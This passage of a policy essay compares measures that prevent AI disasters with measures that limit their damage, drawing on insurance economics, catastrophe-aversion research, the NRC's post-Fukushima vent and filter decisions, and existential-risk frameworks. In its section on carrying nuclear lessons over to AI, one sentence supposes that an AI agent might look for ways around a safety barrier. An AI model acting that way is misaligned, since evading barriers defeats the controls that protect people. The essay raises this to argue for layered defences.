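The last row shows the certain wealth that a person with logarithmic utility, who values every doubling of wealth equally, would accept in place of the gamble. This person would pay to reduce the loss but not its probability. Someone who pays for self-protection and suffers the loss anyway ends up with 70, which is less than the worst outcome without paying, 100. Self-insurance raises the worst outcome to 116.

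In this example, self-protection changes neither the mean nor the variance. Peter explains that it spreads out the outcomes at low levels of wealth and draws them together at high levels. People who mind uncertainty more when they are poor will therefore refuse self-protection. Economists call this attitude downside risk aversion, or prudence.

But a 65% chance is very high, and the result changes when the loss is unlikely. Suppose the same person has only a 2% chance of losing 100 and can pay 1 either to halve the chance or to halve the loss. Average wealth is 198 with either measure or neither. To this person, the gamble is worth 197.25 with neither measure, 197.62 with the chance halved and 197.85 with the loss halved. They would buy either measure, but would prefer to halve the loss.

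Whether a risk-averse person spends more than a risk-neutral person to prevent a loss depends on both the chance of the loss and its size. Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, compared the two when the risk-neutral person spends the optimal amount. If the loss would take half of what is left after that spending, their condition implies that someone with logarithmic utility will spend more than the risk-neutral person as long as the remaining chance of loss is below about 39%. The limit is about 3.7% if the loss would take 99%, and about 0.6% if it would take 99.9%. It falls as the loss grows because the money spent on prevention is missed most by someone who has almost nothing left. A 2% chance of loss is therefore below the limit for a 99% loss but above it for a 99.9% loss.

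These models assume that people pay for a measure at the same moment as they face the loss. Huber (2022), in *Comparative risk aversion in two periods*, separated the payment from the loss in time and still found that greater risk aversion always raised self-insurance, and raised self-protection when the loss was unlikely enough. However, Courbage and colleagues report that greater risk aversion no longer guarantees more spending on self-insurance if it may fail, since a householder with faulty sprinklers can lose both the house and the money spent on the sprinklers.

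None of this reverses the ranking of P and S when they cost the same and work as described. Dionne and Eeckhoudt's result is about whether to buy a measure at all, and it depends on the cost and the loss both coming out of one person's wealth. A government pays for AI safety in money, but the losses in the running example are deaths, so the result matters there only to the extent that the money would have been especially useful during the disaster.

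### Whether the millionth death is worse than the first

People have good reason to be risk-averse about money, since a given loss hurts more when they have less left. It is less obvious why the millionth death in a disaster should count for more than the first, since each victim loses a life.

Governments' cost-benefit analyses normally give every death the same weight. Analysts multiply the expected number of lives saved by a fixed sum, the value of a statistical life, derived from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies this method to nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. It considers a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion and lower the chance of such a catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1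 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years, which is more than the package would cost.

Shulman and Thornley did not need any special aversion to large disasters to make this case. Their sum would be the same if the 181,500 people were going to die in separate accidents. If all the victims in the running example were American, the same method would give P and S the same value, $70 billion a year each.

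Besides being convenient, this neutrality fits people's individual interests. If the risk falls evenly on 330 million Americans, each has a 1 in 33,000 chance of dying in a given year under either measure, so a person who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to prefer S. A planner who prefers it anyway may choose an option that is less safe for everyone. Suppose the planner measures a disaster's badness by the square of the number of deaths. They would then consider P no better than a weaker version of S that leaves a 2% chance of about 707,000 deaths. The weaker version has an expected toll of about 14,100 deaths a year instead of 10,000, so every citizen would be more likely to die. Rheinberger and Treich identify this kind of conflict with individual interests as a general drawback of rules that are sensitive to catastrophe.

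In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued for giving very large disasters extra weight. He thought losing 200 million Americans would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. This is plausible, partly because the survivors might also lose their hospitals, food supply and government. But an analyst can count those losses as part of the disaster's severity. If the losses grow faster than the death toll, even a risk-neutral calculation will then favour S. Including them and also making the planner risk-averse for the same reason would count them twice. Extinction is the extreme case, since it would also prevent every later generation from existing.

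Dying together can be the lesser harm. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective. Each person has a one in four chance of dying however they divide themselves up, but if they all take the same plane, nobody will be left to grieve for the others. The American president and vice president, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. Rheinberger and Treich use both cases to show that attitudes to simultaneous deaths depend on people's relationships to one another, which a count of deaths leaves out.

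### Keeney's argument from fairness

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, found a reason someone might prefer the larger, rarer disaster. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), he proved that anyone who prefers to share risk fairly must also be willing to gamble over the number of deaths.

We can see this with two people whose chances of dying, a and b, are independent. Let u(n) be how good the chooser thinks an outcome with n deaths is. The expected value of u is then

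u(0) + (a + b) × [u(1) − u(0)] + ab × [u(2) − 2u(1) + u(0)]

Suppose the chances must add to 100%. If one person is certain to die and the other is safe, there is exactly one death. If each has a 50% chance, there is a 25% chance of two deaths and a 25% chance of none. Sharing the risk equally leaves the expected number of deaths at one but spreads out the possible tolls. Only the last term of the formula changes, and equal sharing makes ab as large as possible. For a person who prefers equal sharing, the last bracket must therefore be positive, which means the second death seems less bad to them than the first. To be consistent, they must also prefer an even chance of two deaths or none to one certain death, which is the choice of P over S on a small scale.

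Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin tested the idea in the 1980s with a scenario in which 100 islanders had a limited supply of serum. Giving everyone the same dose would leave each person with a 10% chance of dying. Giving all of it to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% chance and the 50 southerners with 15%. Both plans have ten expected deaths, but the equal one has a slightly wider spread of possible death tolls. All but one of the 53 participants chose the equal plan. They gave almost the same answers when asked which plan was fairer, so they probably chose it for its fairness and tolerated the wider spread.

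That suggests a way to resolve Keeney's conflict. He had to express fairness through the number of deaths because his utility function contained nothing else. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler (1985) later counted fairness separately, and distinguished a fair distribution of risk beforehand from a fair distribution of deaths afterwards. Keeney's proof also assumes that people's risks are independent. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich consider this a serious limitation for real catastrophes. An engineered pandemic, for example, would endanger many people at once, so their risks would not be independent.

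If P and S both spread their remaining risk evenly over the same population, fairness is no reason to prefer P. A particular version of S might be unfair, such as a vaccine stockpile that reached only rich countries, but the objection would then be to who gets the vaccine.

### Public attitudes and regulators' limit lines

Regulators have often assumed that the public is especially averse to single large accidents. The American nuclear regulator wrote in 1975 that people seemed readier to accept many small accidents than rare, severe ones, even if the small ones did much more harm in total. Most survey results suggest the opposite. Of the 19 sets of results on choices between risks to life that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show a preference for the more catastrophic option, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. In one survey of 222 people about accidents on the London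 Underground, 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

Among the exceptions, a study of power generation found aversion to catastrophic nuclear accidents, which people dread and can do little to control. Another found strong aversion among 22 senior French administrators, though their responsibility for local safety may have influenced their answers. *Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton et al., 1982), a reply to Keeney's paper of the same title, found that a majority preferred the certain loss of one unidentified person to exposing a whole group to independent risks with the same expected toll. With a group of 100, 100 of the 118 people asked approved of the sacrifice. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 chose to share the risk.

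Wording also has a large effect on people's choices. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. One had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. 72% chose the certain result when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but only 22% did when they were described in terms of deaths. Most of the surveys also concern fewer than 1,000 deaths, and all are hypothetical, so they are weak evidence of how people would want a government to treat a risk of a million deaths.

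Some regulators have nevertheless written catastrophe aversion into their rules. They draw a limit line on the graph of an installation's exceedance curve and require the curve to stay below it:

chance of at least n deaths in a year ≤ C / nᵃ

In TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, C is the base point, the highest allowed chance of at least one death, and the exponent *a* is the slope. According to *Flood risk evaluation*, a textbook chapter, a slope of 1 is risk-neutral, while a slope of 2 requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely. Dutch rules for industrial sites use a slope of 2 and a C of 1 in 1,000. A site may therefore have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing at least ten people in a year, and at most a 1 in 10 million chance of killing at least a hundred. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the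 EU* says that Flanders also has numerical limits of this kind and that the British criteria partly consider them.

When disasters come in one size, as in the running example, we can compare them with such a line by multiplying the probability by the death toll raised to the power *a*. With a slope of 1, P and S both score 10,000. With a slope of 2, P scores 10 billion and S scores 5 billion, so S exceeds the limit by half as much. Both scores are still trillions of times the Dutch limit, which is meant for a single industrial site. A regulator who recorded only whether each measure met the limit would credit neither.

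Rheinberger and Treich object that limits of this sort lack a good theoretical basis. Regulators typically discard every option that fails and apply cost-benefit analysis to the rest, so they are strongly averse to catastrophe in the first step and neutral about it in the second.

### Keeping the value judgement visible

To account for catastrophe aversion, an analyst can replace the number of deaths, x, with x raised to a power g. If g is 1, all deaths count equally. A higher g gives extra weight to large disasters, and a lower one gives them less. The table shows how the choice of g affects P and S, and how many of the victims S would have to save to be as good as P.

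| Power g | Badness of P compared with S | Share of victims S must save to match P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.90 times | 56% |
| 1 | equal | 50% |
| 1.2 | 1.15 times | 44% |
| 2 | 2 times | 29% |

The figure of 0.84 comes from one of Rheinberger's surveys, about road accidents with a handful of deaths, and we have no good reason to think it would hold for a million deaths. More data on AI incidents wouldn't settle the value of g either, because g expresses how much worse we think it is for people to die in one disaster than in several. Tail averages involve a similar judgement, which is implicit in the choice of cut-off.

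A risk estimate should therefore give the probabilities, death tolls and unweighted expected deaths, and state any such weight separately. If it gave only a weighted total, readers couldn't tell whether S scored well because it would save many lives or because the analyst was particularly averse to large disasters. They also couldn't replace the analyst's values with their own.

Separating the two also shows when values are worth arguing about. If S saved only a tenth of the victims instead of half, it would leave a 2% chance of 900,000 deaths. It would then beat P only if g were above about 6.6, which would make a million deaths more than 90 times as bad as half a million. Few people are likely to believe that, so a measure this weak could be judged on the evidence about how many lives it saves.

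## How have nuclear regulators scored containment?

Nuclear regulators have been judging damage-limiting measures for decades. An American power reactor sits inside a containment, a sealed structure of steel and concrete. The containment can keep radioactive material in if the reactor's fuel melts, but it does not make melting less likely. An analyst who reports only how often fuel melts therefore gives even a perfect containment no credit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission knew that its own rules had this gap. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, it had to decide whether the owners of 31 reactors should spend about $15 million per reactor on equipment that would limit the harm from a meltdown without making one less likely.

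### From a damaged core to public harm

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis* divides an accident into three steps. In the first, something goes wrong, such as a power failure or a broken pipe, and the safety systems fail to keep the fuel cool. The measure for this step is core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year of operation. Estimates published in 2016 for 61 American reactors ranged from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and averaged about 5 in 100,000.

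After core damage, the containment either holds or fails. Analysts measure this stage with large early release frequency, which counts only rapid, unmitigated releases that happen before evacuation or other emergency measures can protect people nearby. The average estimate is about 4 in a million, so roughly one core-damage accident in twelve would lead to such a release.

The last step is harm outside the plant, which analysts report as an expected loss in radiation doses, deaths, contaminated land or money.

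A better containment can't change the first measure, and it changes the second only if it prevents a release that would have been both large and early. Suppose a device halves a slow release that begins two days into an accident, after everyone nearby has left. It scores nothing on either measure, though it might save a great deal of farmland. Only the third measure can include that benefit, and even that measure can miss it if the analyst changes only the accident frequencies and reuses existing estimates of the consequences. NRC staff say many analysts do this, and tell them to account for the consequences explicitly when a safety measure would change them.

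### The zero-change problem

The NRC normally applies a two-part test before imposing a new requirement on existing plants. The change must substantially increase safety, and its benefits must justify its cost. The NRC's 2012 paper *Evaluation of Options* quotes the staff's guidance on the first part. That guidance used a numerical screen based on the agency's safety goals, with the caveat that changes with no effect on core damage frequency "cannot be addressed with the safety goal screening criteria".

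The guidance left such changes to case-by-case judgement rather than scoring them at zero, on the grounds that people had proposed so few damage-limiting measures that the gap in the screen hardly mattered. This reasoning seems somewhat circular. Engineers have less reason to develop a proposal if the standard test can't assess it, so the screen may have helped keep the number of proposals low.

### What the vents and filters were worth

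The 31 reactors were boiling-water reactors with General Electric containments, 23 of the Mark I design and eight of the Mark II (Wright 2013, *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents*). These containments are small, so steam and hydrogen from a melting core can quickly raise the pressure inside. Operators can open a vent before the structure fails, but the escaping gas carries radioactive material. Fukushima's reactors had the same designs. Operators there could not work the vents properly, three cores melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the reactor buildings.

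In March 2012, the NRC ordered the owners of all 31 reactors to install reliable vents that would help prevent core damage. The staff then studied two further steps: strengthening the vents so that they would still work in the heat, pressure and radiation that follow a core melt, and adding a filter to catch most of the radioactive material on its way out.

The NRC staff assumed a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per reactor-year, with or without the new equipment. They simulated the possible accidents to estimate the expected population dose, which is the sum of the radiation doses to everyone within 50 miles. Without the new equipment, it was 10.2 rem (a unit of radiation dose) per reactor-year. Dividing by the core damage frequency gives an average of about 510,000 rem per core-damage accident. Stronger vents would lower the expected dose to 5.9 rem per reactor-year, and filtered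 vents would lower it to 2.0.

The staff converted the saving into dollars with this formula:

benefit = rem avoided per year × $2,000 × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 25)) / 0.03

The $2,000 is the agency's value for avoiding one rem. The last factor, 17.59, converts 25 years of equal annual benefits to a present value at a 3% annual discount rate. Stronger vents avoid 4.3 rem a year, so their public health benefit is 4.3 × $2,000 × 17.59, or about $151,000 per reactor. Filtered vents avoid 8.2 rem a year, for a benefit of about $288,000. The table adds the staff's other estimates, in thousands of dollars per reactor.

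| | Stronger vents | Filtered vents |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 151 | 288 |
| Workers' health | 11 | 19 |
| Property outside the plant | 348 | 600 |
| Property at the plant | 268 | 430 |
| Total benefit | 778 | 1,337 |
| Total cost | 2,027 | 16,127 |

Most of the cost is installation, at about $2 million for the vents and $15 million for the filtered system. Some people in the industry thought the filters would cost $30 million to $45 million.

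Filtered vents would avoid 8.2 rem a year, as much as a measure that prevented four in five core-damage accidents, but the screen couldn't assess them. It could have assessed a measure that halved core damage frequency, which would avoid only 5.1 rem a year. Prevention would also save the reactor, which a filter can't do, but that only affects how much credit each measure deserves. A group of senior managers had to decide separately that the vents and filters could go forward to the cost-benefit stage.

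At that stage, the stronger vents cost about 2.6 times their measured benefit and the filtered vents about 12 times. The filter looks even worse as an addition to the stronger vents, because it would add $559,000 of benefit and $14.1 million of cost.

These results depend heavily on the accident frequency. If core damage were ten times as likely, at 20 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the stronger vents would have a net benefit of about $5.7 million and the filtered vents a net cost of about $2.7 million. The stronger vents break even at about 5 in 100,000, roughly the average for American reactors. Filtered vents break even at about 24 in 100,000, more than twice the highest of the 2016 estimates.

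Severity mattered as much. The staff simulated a much larger release, in which the water inside the containment trapped little of the radioactive material. A filter would then avoid nearly 4 million rem of radiation exposure and $33 billion in economic losses per accident. At the original accident frequency, the avoided exposure is worth $2.8 million and the avoided losses $11.6 million, which together almost cover the cost of the filtered system.

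### Why the staff recommended filters anyway

The staff conceded that the measured benefits did not cover the costs, but still recommended filters. Their main reason was defence in depth, the principle that safety should not depend on any single barrier. American reactors have three layers of defence. The operators try to prevent core damage, the containment holds in any radioactive material that escapes from the fuel, and emergency planners evacuate or shelter the public.

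The second layer was weak at these plants. A 1990 study of one reactor with a Mark I containment found that the containment would fail in about three quarters of core-damage accidents. The agency had accepted this partly because boiling-water reactors have many ways of pumping water into the core, which makes core damage less likely. When the staff multiplied the two probabilities, the risk of a large release looked similar to that of other designs. But many of those pumps depend on electric power, and a long blackout can disable them together. At Fukushima, the operators lost cooling and had trouble with the vents in the same accident.

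The NRC staff listed other benefits that their dollar figures left out. They had not modelled accidents involving several reactors on one site, although three had melted down at Fukushima. Operators might open a vent more readily if they knew it had a filter. Evacuation protects people but leaves the land contaminated, while a filter helps protect both. The staff also counted 44 boiling-water reactors outside the United States, of which 13 already had filtered vents and another 25 had owners who had committed to installing them.

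The analysts could have included some of this in their calculation. If they had believed there was an 18% chance that core damage was ten times as frequent as they had assumed, the average frequency would have been about 5 in 100,000, enough to justify the stronger vents without any appeal to defence in depth. Even certainty of the higher frequency would not have justified the filtered vents. The staff would also have needed larger estimates of the damage, or a separate preference for a second strong barrier.

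Both reasons are respectable, but they need different kinds of argument. Analysts can improve an estimate with better evidence, while preferring two barriers to one is a value judgement, and someone has to decide how much to spend on it.

### The 2013 order and its critics

The NRC's five commissioners make the final decision. In January 2013 they asked the staff for earlier cases in which unquantified benefits had justified a change that the numbers did not support (Vietti-Cook, 2013, *Staff Requirements*). In March they approved the stronger vents and sent the question of filters to rulemaking, a slower process with public comment. They voted 4–1 against ordering filters immediately, according to *NRC Commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, an account by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear. Only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, supported the staff, though three of the other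 four were willing to pursue filtering through rulemaking.

The commissioners accepted a defence-in-depth argument only for the cheaper measure, stronger vents. In NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2013), they called the vents a cost-justified safety improvement and named defence in depth as one of the more important reasons. The measured benefits fell short of the costs by about $1.2 million per reactor, so the commissioners in effect judged the unmeasured benefits to be worth at least that much. They didn't state how large a shortfall they would have accepted.

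The order also treated the two uses of a vent differently under the law. The commissioners held that vents for preventing core damage were necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, a standard under which the agency may not consider costs. Keeping the same vents working after core damage had to pass a cost-benefit test, and the commissioners judged it worth the cost. The NRC has also applied the adequate-protection standard to some measures that limit damage, including emergency planning, so this isn't a general rule.

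David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, had argued for filters before the decision. In *Filtered Containment Vents During Beyond Design Basis Events* (Lochbaum, 2012), he pointed out that plants filter their gases most thoroughly in normal operation and least thoroughly in a severe accident, when there is the most radioactivity to catch. He also thought that owners had no financial reason to fix this. A filter doesn't reduce a plant's premium under the federal nuclear liability scheme, and it doesn't lower core damage frequency either.

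Lochbaum complained that the agency and the industry carried out "probability studies rather than real risk studies". That was a fair description of the screen, but less fair to the staff, who two months later published a detailed estimate of the harm that filters would avoid. He also overstated when he claimed that owners would get no return. The staff's figures include $430,000 per reactor in avoided losses at the plant, but that is tiny compared with $15 million, so he was probably right that few owners would install filters voluntarily.

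Commissioner Kristine Svinicki had suggested that a filter would never be needed because too many things would have to go wrong first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* has a good reply, which is that exactly the same things must go wrong before anyone needs a vent without a filter, and the commissioners had voted unanimously to require vents. Low probability alone therefore can't justify accepting vents and rejecting filters. A better reason is that filters cost much more per unit of harm avoided, and that the 2012 vents also help prevent core damage.

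### Why the staff dropped filters in 2015

The staff changed their minds after two years of work on the proposed rule, and Satorius (2015) explained why to the commissioners in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*. A more detailed model, in which the staff had more confidence, gave a lower frequency of core damage from long power failures. The staff had also found that pumping water onto the molten core would often stop it from melting through the containment wall. The water would also help in some accidents where radioactive material bypassed the filter, and owners already planned to pump it in to comply with the 2013 order.

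The health risk also looked very small. The agency's 1986 safety goals limit the added risk of death for people living near a plant. The limits are a thousandth of the risk Americans already face from other accidents, and a thousandth of their existing risk of dying from cancer. Satorius reported no risk of early death in any case the staff analysed, and a cancer risk less than a tenth of the limit. For the selected accident, the risks stayed within the limits even when the analysts assumed nobody evacuated.

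This is a strong argument that people living near these plants were already well protected, but a weaker one about the value of filters. The staff concluded that filters could not be a "substantial" improvement because the risks were already below the limits without them. By that reasoning, no further measure could qualify, even one that eliminated the remaining risk for a few dollars. The limits also concern an individual's chance of dying, which can stay low even if a large area becomes uninhabitable. Satorius acknowledged that filters would reduce land loss and the number of people needing long-term protection, but neither benefit counted toward the safety goals.

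The lower accident frequency also reflected only some causes of accidents. The model covered power failures caused by earthquakes and by events inside the plant, and it excluded sabotage and terrorism. *Technical Basis for the Containment Protection and Release Reduction Rulemaking* (Barr, Basu and colleagues, 2018) describes the modelled causes as the most significant contributors to risk. That may be right for most American sites, but the model did not include external flooding, such as the tsunami flooding at Fukushima.

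Satorius noted that most countries require filters for the majority of their nuclear plants, apparently because they consider it sufficient that filters would help in a severe accident. The American staff multiplied that benefit by the low probability of such an accident, so the two sides could reach opposite decisions even if they agreed about what a filter does.

The staff still wanted a rule that would make the vent and water requirements permanent. Enformable's *A Fukushima Lesson Unlearned* (2015) reported that the commissioners voted 3–1 on August 19, 2015, against proceeding with that rule. Jeff Baran dissented. Senator Edward Markey objected that the agency would not even seek public comment on filters, in a statement reproduced in Three Mile Island Alert's *Markey* (2015). The 2013 order remained in force, so the reactors still had to have the stronger vents.

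### A separate target for containment

Regulators can also avoid the zero-change problem by giving containment its own target. The usual measure is the conditional containment failure probability, the chance that the containment fails if the core is damaged. For new American reactor designs, the target is usually given as 0.1, meaning that the containment should fail in no more than one core-damage accident in ten. The Mark I containment in the 1990 study would have missed this target, with a failure probability of about three in four.

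A conditional target like this quantifies defence in depth. A limit on the frequency of large releases lets a designer make up for a weak containment by making core damage rarer, as the NRC had accepted for the Mark I. The conditional target requires a good containment however unlikely core damage may be, which protects the public if the estimate of core damage frequency turns out to be much too low.

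But the target can also penalise prevention. Suppose a reactor would have ten core-damage accidents in a million years, and its containment would fail in one of them. It just meets the target of 0.1. Engineers then find a way to prevent five of the nine accidents that the containment would have handled. The containment still fails in one of the remaining five, so the conditional probability of failure rises to 0.2. The reactor now misses the target, although it has half as many accidents and the same number of containment failures.

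The measure also treats every failure alike, however much radioactive material it releases. NRC staff now use large early release frequency instead. This does not penalise prevention, because preventing an accident can never raise the frequency of releases, but it again lets a low core damage frequency make up for a weak containment. A regulator who wants to see both prevention and containment could report the core damage frequency and the conditional probability side by side, without setting a fixed limit for either.

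### What carries over to AI

The three-step chain fits AI incidents fairly well. In the running example, the 20% chance that an incident starts corresponds to core damage frequency, the 10% chance that it escalates to the conditional failure of containment, and the million deaths to the harm. If a regulator screened AI safety measures only by their effect on the first number, it would miss the benefit of an emergency shutdown or a vaccine stockpile, just as screening by core damage frequency misses the benefit of the filter. The regulator could avoid this by asking for all three numbers, with and without the measure.

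Nuclear engineers, however, have much better evidence for their numbers, including decades of operating experience, records of how often pumps and valves fail, and detailed studies of individual plants. The NRC staff still thought it necessary to test a frequency ten times higher than their best estimate. Nobody has a comparable record of AI incidents escalating into mass deaths, and developers replace their models far more often than utilities replace reactors. An estimate of 2% a year for an AI disaster would therefore rest mostly on judgement, unlike a core damage frequency.

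NRC staff tell analysts not to credit a system that has no reliability data. If we applied this rule strictly to AI, an untested shutdown system would get no credit, and neither would most untested preventive measures. The rule gives developers a good reason to run tests, but it would be a poor guide to which measures to develop first, since the easiest measures to test aren't necessarily the most useful.

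Severity is also harder to estimate for AI incidents than for reactor accidents. A reactor holds a known amount of radioactive material, and engineers can simulate how far the wind would carry it. The only comparable limit we have for an AI incident is the size of the world's population. A human attacker or an AI agent might also look for ways around a barrier, which molten fuel can't do, so a barrier that passed every test could still fail in a real incident.

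These differences seem to strengthen the case for defence in depth. In *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, Nourbakhsh suggests that regulators should rely on calculated risk when the uncertainty and the stakes are low, and on defence in depth when both are high. AI disasters would belong in the second group. But without limits, defence in depth could justify any barrier, however expensive. Nourbakhsh also quotes a warning from the NRC's safety advisers that it needs limits, which should depend on how uncertain the risk estimates are.

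The staff's break-even calculation is one way to set such a limit without a reliable probability of disaster. Measure S would save 500,000 lives in a disaster, which are worth $3.5 trillion at the $7 million a life that Shulman and Thornley used. If S cost $10 billion a year, it would pay for itself as long as the annual chance of disaster was at least 0.29%, or about 1 in 350. People who put that chance at 1% and people who put it at 5% could then agree to buy it. But the calculation still depends on how well S works. If S saved only a tenth of the victims, or 100,000 people, the chance of disaster would have to be at least 1.4%, and the two groups would no longer agree.

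## Does damage limitation count in estimates of existential risk?

Many estimates of AI risk count only existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A disaster that kills a million people falls far short, so neither Measure P nor Measure S would change such an estimate unless the disaster could set off something much worse. Even a measure that saved billions of lives would not change the estimate if humanity was going to recover from the disaster anyway. As with any threshold, a damage-limiting measure counts only if it keeps some outcomes from crossing it.

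### Where the threshold lies

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from one person to all future generations, and severity from barely noticeable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. A risk is existential if it is crushing for all or nearly all future generations. Examples include extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a technologically advanced future that goes irreparably wrong.

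To explain why this threshold matters, Bostrom quoted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years or so and survivors could have descendants throughout that time.

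Suppose one measure would cut the toll of an AI disaster from 99% of humanity to 50%, saving about 3.9 billion people. Another, perhaps a network of shelters, would cut it from 100% to 99%, saving about 80 million. If any survivors would recover, only the shelters would reduce existential risk.

Bostrom argued for accepting this. By his most conservative estimate, the future could contain 10¹⁶ human lives, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. If the 99% disaster has a 2% chance of happening, cutting its toll to 50% saves 78 million in expectation. Anyone who values future lives as much as present ones therefore makes little error by ignoring the difference between 99% and 50%, as long as some other project reduces existential risk even slightly. Bostrom's resulting "maxipok" rule, which he offered only as a rule of thumb,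 is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

A safety measure that makes a disaster smaller but no rarer doesn't reduce existential risk if survivors would always recover, but it can reduce that risk a great deal if they might not. Suppose the disaster has a 2% chance of happening, and a civilisation has a 10% chance of never recovering if it loses 99% of its people and a 1% chance if it loses half. Cutting the toll from 99% to 50% then lowers existential risk from 0.2% to 0.02%, a reduction of nine tenths. To score such a measure, an analyst needs to estimate the chance of recovery at each level of damage.

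The threshold is also less definite than it looks. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compared several ways of defining it. The narrowest counts only premature extinction, which she found useful but too limited, because it omits outcomes such as a permanent global dictatorship. She preferred a definition based on expected value. Leaving aside some refinements about which probabilities to use, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if

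E[V] − E[V after the event] > α × (E[V] − E[V after extinction])

V is the value of the future, and α is "a large fraction". Greaves suggested 90% but thought 50% would also be reasonable. She considered this vagueness appropriate because the concept is vague. It is acceptable in a discussion of priorities, but a damage-limiting measure's score can depend entirely on which figure the analyst picks.

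One of her examples is a global dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. Suppose a measure raises that chance to 30%. For simplicity, suppose also that a lasting dictatorship is as bad as extinction and that overthrowing it restores the full value of the future.

| What counts as an existential catastrophe | Credit for raising the chance of overthrow from 1% to 30% |
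|---|---|
| Premature extinction | None, because the dictatorship never counted |
| Losing the best future that was still possible | None, because a 1% chance already kept that future possible |
| Losing more than 50% of expected value | None, because the loss falls from 99% to 70% and still counts |
| Losing more than 90% of expected value | Full, because a 70% loss no longer counts |
| Losing most of the value, judged by what actually happens | Partial, because the chance of such a loss falls from 99% to 70% |

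Greaves used the example to reject the definition based on the best possible future, since a 1% chance of escape hardly makes the dictatorship acceptable. The definition in the last row seems the most useful of the five for scoring, because it credits a measure in proportion to how much easier it makes recovery. But it still has a cut-off for partial losses. If the dictatorship could be made milder but never overthrown, all five definitions could give no credit for making it milder.

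### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, split the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global, as a quarantine can stop an epidemic. Resilience, in their narrower sense of the word, keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or ruling out a long-term recovery. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is then

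p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it becomes global once it has started, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, then p is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Halving any one factor halves p, to 1 in 2,000. But equal cuts in percentage points have unequal effects. Taking five points off c halves the chance of extinction, taking five points off g lowers it by a quarter, and taking five points off e eliminates it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask how many times they can halve each probability with the money they have.

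They conclude that a large budget should usually go to all three layers, because each layer gets harder to improve as the cheap improvements run out. Suppose halving any factor costs $1 billion the first time and $2 billion the second. Spending $3 billion on one layer would halve its factor twice and reduce the chance of extinction to 1 in 4,000, while spending $1 billion on each layer would reduce it to 1 in 8,000. With only $1 billion, it would make sense to pick whichever layer was cheapest to improve.

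For some risks, improving one layer is nearly hopeless. A catastrophic strike by a large asteroid would almost certainly be global from the start, so g is close to 100% and very hard to halve. Planners would do better to spend on deflecting asteroids and on securing the food supply.

This model fairly credits damage-limiting measures for any reduction in the risk of extinction, but people also care about other outcomes. Suppose a catastrophe kills a million people if it stays local, a billion if it becomes global, and all eight billion if it ends in extinction.

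| | No measure | Halve c (prevention) | Halve g (response) | Halve e (resilience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it becomes global | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of extinction | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Expected deaths | 27.1 million | 13.5 million | 13.6 million | 23.6 million |

Prevention, response and resilience each halve the chance of extinction, but resilience saves only about a quarter as many of the people alive today as either of the others. It turns half of the extinctions into global catastrophes that still kill a billion people each, and it doesn't help the victims of catastrophes that humanity would have survived anyway. Someone who also counts future generations would rate the three measures almost equally, because most of the lives at stake would then be future lives that extinction would prevent.

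Forecasts can show how much is at stake in each layer if forecasters are asked about more than one threshold. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and AI extinction, defined as a fall in the human population below 5,000. The median AI expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of extinction at 3%. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave median estimates of 2.13% and 0.38%. These figures illustrate the method but are too old to be a good guide to current opinion.

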